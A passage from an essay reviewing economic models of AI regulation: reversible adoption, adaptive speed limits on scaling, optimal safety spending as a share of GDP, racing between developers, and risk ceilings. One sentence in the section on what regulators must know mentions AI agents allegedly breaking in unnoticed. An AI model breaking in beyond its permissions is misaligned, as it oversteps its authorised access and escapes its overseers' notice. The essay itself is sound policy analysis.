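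The best choice also depends on whether adoption is reversible. In the table below, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. (The figures follow from Gans's expressions for expected welfare, because two of the summary formulas in the 2024 manuscript contain slips.)

| Belief that AI is harmful | Adoption if nobody can learn | Adoption if use reveals harm and is reversible | Adoption if use reveals harm and is irreversible |
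|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 27% | None | Full | 45% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 40% | None | None | None |

If a regulator believes there is a 35% chance that AI is harmful, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.4 in the first period. The regulator stops if AI turns out to be harmful, so the expected gain in the second period is 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59. Trying AI is worthwhile because this gain exceeds the initial loss. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should hold back a little, while a mildly pessimistic one should still allow a partial trial.

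Gans mainly has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. The argument against a general pause is strong for slow, cumulative harm, because laboratory tests can't show what happens to public trust when millions of people get their news from chatbots. But that trust may be impossible to restore, so the last column of the table, which supports starting in a few places and expanding gradually, is probably a better guide than the column before it. The argument against a pause fails for an engineered epidemic, because the first sign of harm could be the epidemic itself. Controlled trials can reveal some of that danger before the model is released.

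Governments can also make adoption easier to reverse. Gans suggests funding research into several AI designs, so that people can switch if the leading one proves harmful. In nuclear power, early choices made for military reasons shaped the industry for decades, though other designs might have been safer and more efficient. Preparing to limit the damage from AI would also help, because regulators have less need to find out about the worst outcome in advance if it is less severe.

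### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. A developer scales up a technology that it can't scale back down, and people learn about the dangers both from the scaling and from the passage of time. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it gets a larger share of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the developer knows or how selfish it is.

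Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator uses only its own information to work out how quickly it would scale up the technology, and forbids the developer to go faster. The developer pays no tax if it stays within the limit. As evidence comes in, the regulator changes how much further the technology may go. This resembles an if-then rule, except that it limits the pace of development instead of requiring a particular safeguard.

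An example shows why the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer knows. Suppose society would gain 10 from the next step if the technology is safe and lose 10 if it is dangerous. The developer would also gain 10 but would lose only 2, because bankruptcy would cap its loss. Society should take the step if the chance of danger is below 50%, but the developer will take it unless the chance is above 83%. The speed limit stops the developer from going faster but lets it go slower. If it does go slower, it must have learned something alarming, since it had so little to lose, and society benefits from its caution. The speed limit therefore leaves society at least as well off, on average, as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly.

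A regulator would also have no reason to abandon the speed limit later. A tax on progress below the limit might make the developer stop too soon, and the regulator would then want to waive it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among policies with the same worst-case guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit avoids such problems. The speed limit still works if slower scaling also gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

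The proof assumes an infinite penalty for breaking the limit, so nobody breaks it. The fines in American frontier AI laws are far smaller. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal.

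### How much safety is worth buying

Governments can also pay for safety directly. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. If the danger is one or two decades away, this could justify spending 5% to 10% of gross domestic product (GDP) every year, before allowing for how well the spending works. For comparison, the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

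In the full model's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
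| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable part | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Except for the last row, these figures count only people alive today. Better methods can raise the best amount to spend, because each dollar achieves more, or lower it, because a smaller budget may be enough.

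Jones then ran the model ten million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. One percent of GDP is about $850 a year for an American with average income.

A rough test for when that happens is to multiply the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of removing the risk, measured in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile only if the product is above 1. In the baseline, it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The product would be 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective, and 0.3 if the risk were 0.1%. In either case, the best policy would be to spend nothing.

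The average of 8.1% is therefore a poor target for a government that doesn't know whether safety spending works. A more sensible approach would be to start with a smaller programme whose effects can be measured, and expand it if the results are good. This approach has quasi-option value, which Jones's model leaves out because it assumes the government learns nothing along the way.

### When a rival does not wait

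All four models leave out rivals. The models by Acemoglu and Lensman, by Gans, and by Jones each describe what a single decision-maker should do for a whole society, and the model by Koh and Sanguanmoo includes one regulator and one developer.

The advice to wait can reverse if a rival has not waited. Suppose that, in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, another country has already adopted the new technology, and any disaster would do the same damage at home whether or not the home country had adopted it too. Waiting would no longer avoid the damage, so the home country should switch at once and collect its 0.2 a year. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds, in a model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, that the risk of a catastrophe that would strike every competitor equally does not affect whether each one waits or deploys. The argument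 is weaker if every new adopter makes the disaster more likely, because waiting then still reduces the risk.

Competition can also lead companies to shift resources from safety towards speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows this effect in a model when the same total resources are divided among more companies. Past a critical market size, companies in the model race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

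Rivals don't always race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. If either company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose racing raises a company's profits by 20% a year, a rival's racing lowers them by 10%, safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, and getting ahead of it carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. The model then gives three outcomes.

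| Yearly risk of disaster once a company is ahead of safety | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race, and no lasting agreement to keep to the safe pace can hold |
| 5% to 10% | They may either race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | They can keep to the safe pace, and endless racing is no longer stable |

Most people would find a 4% yearly chance of disaster intolerable, but these companies would race anyway because they count only their own lost profits. In the middle range, a government could do a lot of good just by convincing each company that the other would slow down too. This is harder if companies can hide their most capable models, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. That is a good reason for laws to cover models that developers use only internally, as the American state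 laws do.

### Probabilities that nobody agrees on

These models can give very different advice depending on the probabilities people put into them. In the example with 3% growth, someone who starts with a 5% belief in disaster should wait about eight months before adopting the technology, while someone who starts at 50% should wait 30 years. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When he let the risk range up to 10%, optimal spending averaged 20.7% of GDP.

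A regulator following the rule would accept some risks because they are distant, even though the damage could be permanent. Suppose a real disaster would take 50 years to arrive on average, instead of ten. Under the rule, a sector where the believed probability of disaster is 20% should then adopt at once, because the yearly danger is so low that the gain of 0.2 outweighs it.

Acemoglu and Lensman's treatment of years without a disaster is also questionable. They assume a single technology that is either safe or not, so each such year is evidence that it is safe. But AI companies replace their models several times a year, and a weak model's good record is poor evidence about a stronger one. METR made a similar point when it attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities. If a new generation of AI reset the estimated probability of disaster to 20% every five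 years, the estimate would never fall below about 13%, so a sector like the one in the example would never adopt AI.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit protects society against mistakes about the developer, but a regulator who underestimates the danger will still set the limit too high. Sunstein's principle of guarding against the worst case does not require an estimate of how likely the danger is, but unlike a falling estimate, it can't show when the danger has passed.

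### What a regulator would have to know

The best taxes in Acemoglu and Lensman's model require officials to know the damage in every sector and how much of it companies would ignore, which they concede would be hard. Gans's regulator needs less information in advance but has to notice harm when it occurs. If officials detect only half of all harms, a regulator who initially sees a 20% chance that the technology is harmful should still see about an 11% chance after full adoption with no detected harm. OpenAI's alleged failure to notice its own agents' break-in suggests that the real detection rate may be lower than half. The argument for early adoption therefore depends on incident reporting and monitoring.

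Jones's model depends on how much safety each dollar buys, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines a regulator that must set rules without knowing this. The regulator wants to keep the monthly danger from AI below a ceiling. It also wants no AI milestone to arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival doesn't take the lead.

Gan's illustration uses judgments from the AI Futures Project. Without better safety methods, its most capable model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which at the assumed rate of progress would take about 17 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so a 12-month delay gives the company 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as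 assumed, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the 30-month deadline.

One workable policy is for the company to do only safety research at first, then develop its models at the usual pace. This delays every milestone by the length of the safety-only period. But the company's computing power doubles every six months, so after a one-year delay the same development work would take an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety. If safety research were just productive enough for this policy to work, the policy would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two.

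A regulator could instead fix how much computing power goes to safety and let the level of danger vary. This would be easier to enforce than a ceiling on danger because officials can inspect data centres, though they would still have to check that work labelled as safety research really was safety research. A ceiling on danger would require independent assessors to estimate each month how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show how uncertain such estimates still are.
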